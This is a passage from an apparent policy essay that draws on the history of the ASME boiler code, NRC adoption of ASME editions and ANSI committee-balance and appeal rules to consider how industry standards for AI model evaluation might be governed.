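*Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for the rarity of catastrophic failures today. The size of the improvement is hard to determine because the Hartford company's early counts covered explosions, while the National Board's later counts used a much broader definition of incidents. The Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) gives 2,612 North American incidents for 1995 and 2,087 for 1996. Those totals are more than ten times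 the 1880 figure, but this does not mean that boilers became more dangerous.

Several other things were making boilers safer. American insurers had been inspecting them since 1866, half a century before the code. According to Fitch, insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, of which 184,240 were dangerous.

The 1915 list gives an idea of how much a construction code could achieve. Scale, sediment and corrosion, which build up in use however well a boiler is made, accounted for 55% of the defects and 24% of the dangerous ones. Faulty bracing, stay bolts, riveting and layered plates, which have more to do with construction, accounted for less than 5% of the dangerous defects. These categories are rough, since a poor design can also crack a plate years later, and owners who bought insurance may have had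 better boilers than average. ASME had also asked its committee to cover the care of boilers in service, but owners could ignore those rules until an inspector came.

Locomotive boilers provide a rough comparison because insurers covered few of them. A federal agency had started to control their design, construction and inspection a few years before Fitch wrote. He noticed fewer explosions in the year or two before his paper, though he gave no figures. Insurers can't have caused that decline, and ASME's code was probably too new to explain it. Government rules and inspection may therefore have reduced explosions without insurers or the code, although better steel could have helped.

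The code probably helped reduce boiler accidents, mainly by giving inspectors in different states the same things to check. A researcher could estimate its effect by comparing accident rates between states that adopted it early and states that adopted it late. But if states hired inspectors at the same time as they adopted the code, the comparison would show only the combined effect.

### How the nuclear regulator edits the text

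ASME's codes now also cover nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopts them "by reference", which means that its regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a, names an edition of the code and makes the provisions in that edition legally binding. Federal law requires agencies to use such standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical.

The NRC explains its method in a proposed rule from February (Federal Register (2026)). Its staff sit on ASME's committees and debate drafts with the other members, who include plant operators. They then discuss each change with colleagues at the agency, and managers approve the agency's position. When the NRC adopts an edition, it can strike out or tighten individual provisions, which gives it finer control than the European Commission has over harmonised standards. It must justify each part it leaves out.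 NRC staff can also object during drafting, whereas the SEC normally waits for FINRA to file a finished rule.

One proposed condition concerns repaired welds. After most weld repairs, plant workers must pressurize the system and check for leaks. ASME's 2023 edition lets them skip this test for many welds in safety systems, including emergency cooling, if they have examined the weld's surface or interior, for example with ultrasound. The NRC wants to prohibit this exemption. It says pressure tests have found flaws that examinations missed, and that a leak straight after a repair indicates a problem with the quality of the work.

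Suppose that examinations miss 10 of every 100 flawed welds, and that a pressure test would catch half of those 10. If workers skip the pressure test, ten flawed welds get through instead of five. An AI developer would take a similar risk by skipping a simulation of an attack because its model had done badly on benchmarks.

NRC staff take part in ASME's committees, but the exemption still ended up in the code, so the agency also needed the power to strike it out.

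ASME also lifted several limits on clamping damaged pipes, partly because the NRC had allowed such clamps in individual cases. The NRC replied that one of those approvals was for a discharge line that did not affect the system's ability to remove heat. The NRC wants to restore the limits because clamps on many joints could together weaken a system. An AI regulator that granted one company an exception could expect to see it proposed later as a general rule.

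The NRC sometimes relaxes its conditions too. Since 2002 it has required certain inspectors to renew their certificates every three years, although ASME's text allowed five. In August 2024 ASME sent the agency its reasons for dropping the condition, including evidence that regular hands-on practice kept inspectors proficient. The NRC agreed and now proposes to remove the condition. ASME also added the NRC's requirements on underwater welding to its own text.

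This adoption process is slow. The NRC adopted the 2021 edition in August 2024 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021–2022 Code Editions*, 2024) and, as of February 2026, had only proposed adopting the 2023 edition. An AI regulator would have to work much faster.

It also requires an agency willing to use its powers. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes a separate proposal that would let plants request alternatives to more of the regulation's requirements. Plants would still need the NRC's permission, so the effect would depend on how readily the agency gave it.

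### Balance, objections and appeals

The boiler code is an American National Standard, so ASME must follow procedures set by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). These procedures (ANSI, 2025) require a standards body to let anyone with a direct and material interest take part, without undue financial barriers. It must announce its projects and invite public comment. It must also try to resolve every relevant objection and give the objector its reasons in writing. If an objection remains unresolved, the voting members must see it and have a chance to change their votes.

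ANSI's traditional criterion for safety standards is that no interest group may hold more than a third of the voting seats. The standards body must consider at least three groups: producers, users and people with a general interest. It should classify consultants by the employer or sponsor they represent, and anyone with an interest in the standard can ask for the members' names and affiliations. Companies alone made up 38% of the people whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified on the European AI committee, so they would have exceeded ANSI's one-third limit.

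The one-third limit is weaker than it sounds. ANSI calls it a historical criterion and can approve a different one. A body that lacks balance must try to recruit more people, but ANSI does not require the body to stop work while it recruits. Nobody has to test whether one interest dominates unless someone complains in writing.

The limit also doesn't guarantee that the smaller groups decide the result. ANSI's example voting rule requires a majority of members to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. The table applies this rule to a committee of ten producers, ten users and ten general-interest members, assuming nobody abstains.

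| Members who vote | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, with only producers in favour | 10 | 20 | 33% | Fails |
| 16, with producers and one other in favour | 11 | 5 | 69% | Passes |
| All 30, with producers and users in favour | 20 | 10 | 67% | Passes |

Producers can therefore win with one ally if enough other people do not vote. Boiler code committees consist of volunteers nominated for their expertise (ASME), and volunteering regularly is easier for people whose employers pay for their time.

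Producers and users together can also pass a standard over everyone else's objections. That was less worrying for boilers, because factory owners did not want their boilers to explode. But the companies that buy AI models may want more capable ones as soon as possible, while a pathogen made with a model could kill people who never used it. ANSI suggests "directly affected public" as an additional group but doesn't require it. A committee on pause thresholds would need to include that group, with funding for its members.

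Someone who believes a committee ignored an objection can appeal on procedural grounds. But if the committee considered the objection and reached the wrong answer, ANSI's rules do not guarantee an appeal, although a standards body may offer one.

*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a Supreme Court case about the boiler code, shows that a company can use a standard against a competitor without a formal vote. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, after a short delay. An executive at its main competitor was also vice-chair of the ASME subcommittee that dealt with such devices, and he helped to draft a question to ASME about the delay. The subcommittee's chair, who worked for the Hartford insurance company, replied with a letter implying that the delay was unsafe. The competitor then used the letter to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The court held ASME liable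 under competition law.

Limits on voting seats could not have prevented this, because the committee never voted on the letter. The chair came from an insurer instead of a manufacturer, and that didn't help either. One case can't show how often companies misuse their positions. But a standard on AI testing would also need official interpretations, for example of whether a particular harness counts as adequate elicitation, and the people who issue them should have no stake in the answer.

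### Could the same conditions exist elsewhere?

Boilers suited an industry standard partly because their failures, like the one in Brockton, were obvious to people outside the company that made them. An AI model's dangerous ability can go unnoticed outside the company that built it. To measure how visible failures are in another field, a researcher could list serious incidents and record who first reported each one. If it was usually the producer, a good safety record might only mean that producers had kept other failures secret.

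Buyers and insurers also lost money when a boiler exploded. Fitch warned that cutting inspection costs could increase losses by much more than it saved, so an insurer had a commercial reason to be strict. In another field, one could check whether insurers cover the harm in question and how much they spend on inspection. Fitch thought the timing and cost of the worst explosions were as unpredictable as an earthquake's. But the Brockton explosion caused only about $250,000 in property damage, and policies of several hundred thousand dollars were no longer unusual when he wrote. No insurer could pay for a pandemic, so insurance would protect a developer much less against that loss, and an insurer would have less reason to inspect for it.

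The physics was well understood by the time ASME wrote its code. *The Causes of Boiler Explosions*, an article from the period, says that investigators could usually give a definite cause. For a cylindrical boiler, engineers could estimate

bursting pressure = steel strength × plate thickness × seam efficiency ÷ radius.

A boiler with a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plate, steel that withstands 55,000 pounds per square inch and seams 80% as strong as the plate would burst at about 733 pounds per square inch. A rule that allowed a fifth of this pressure would limit the boiler to 147 pounds per square inch. An inspector could check the plate with a gauge and the steel with a sample. Another field can test whether its measurements are this settled by having several laboratories measure the same object without seeing each other's results. AI evaluation would probably do badly on this test, since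 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the scoring convention.

The last advantage was that the regulator could judge the text. The NRC noticed that a new exemption would remove a useful test, and it could explain why. Before relying on an AI agency to do the same, a government could give the agency's staff a draft evaluation standard with several deliberate weaknesses and see how many they found. The weaknesses might include a rule that requires only weak elicitation or a scoring convention that hides successful attacks.
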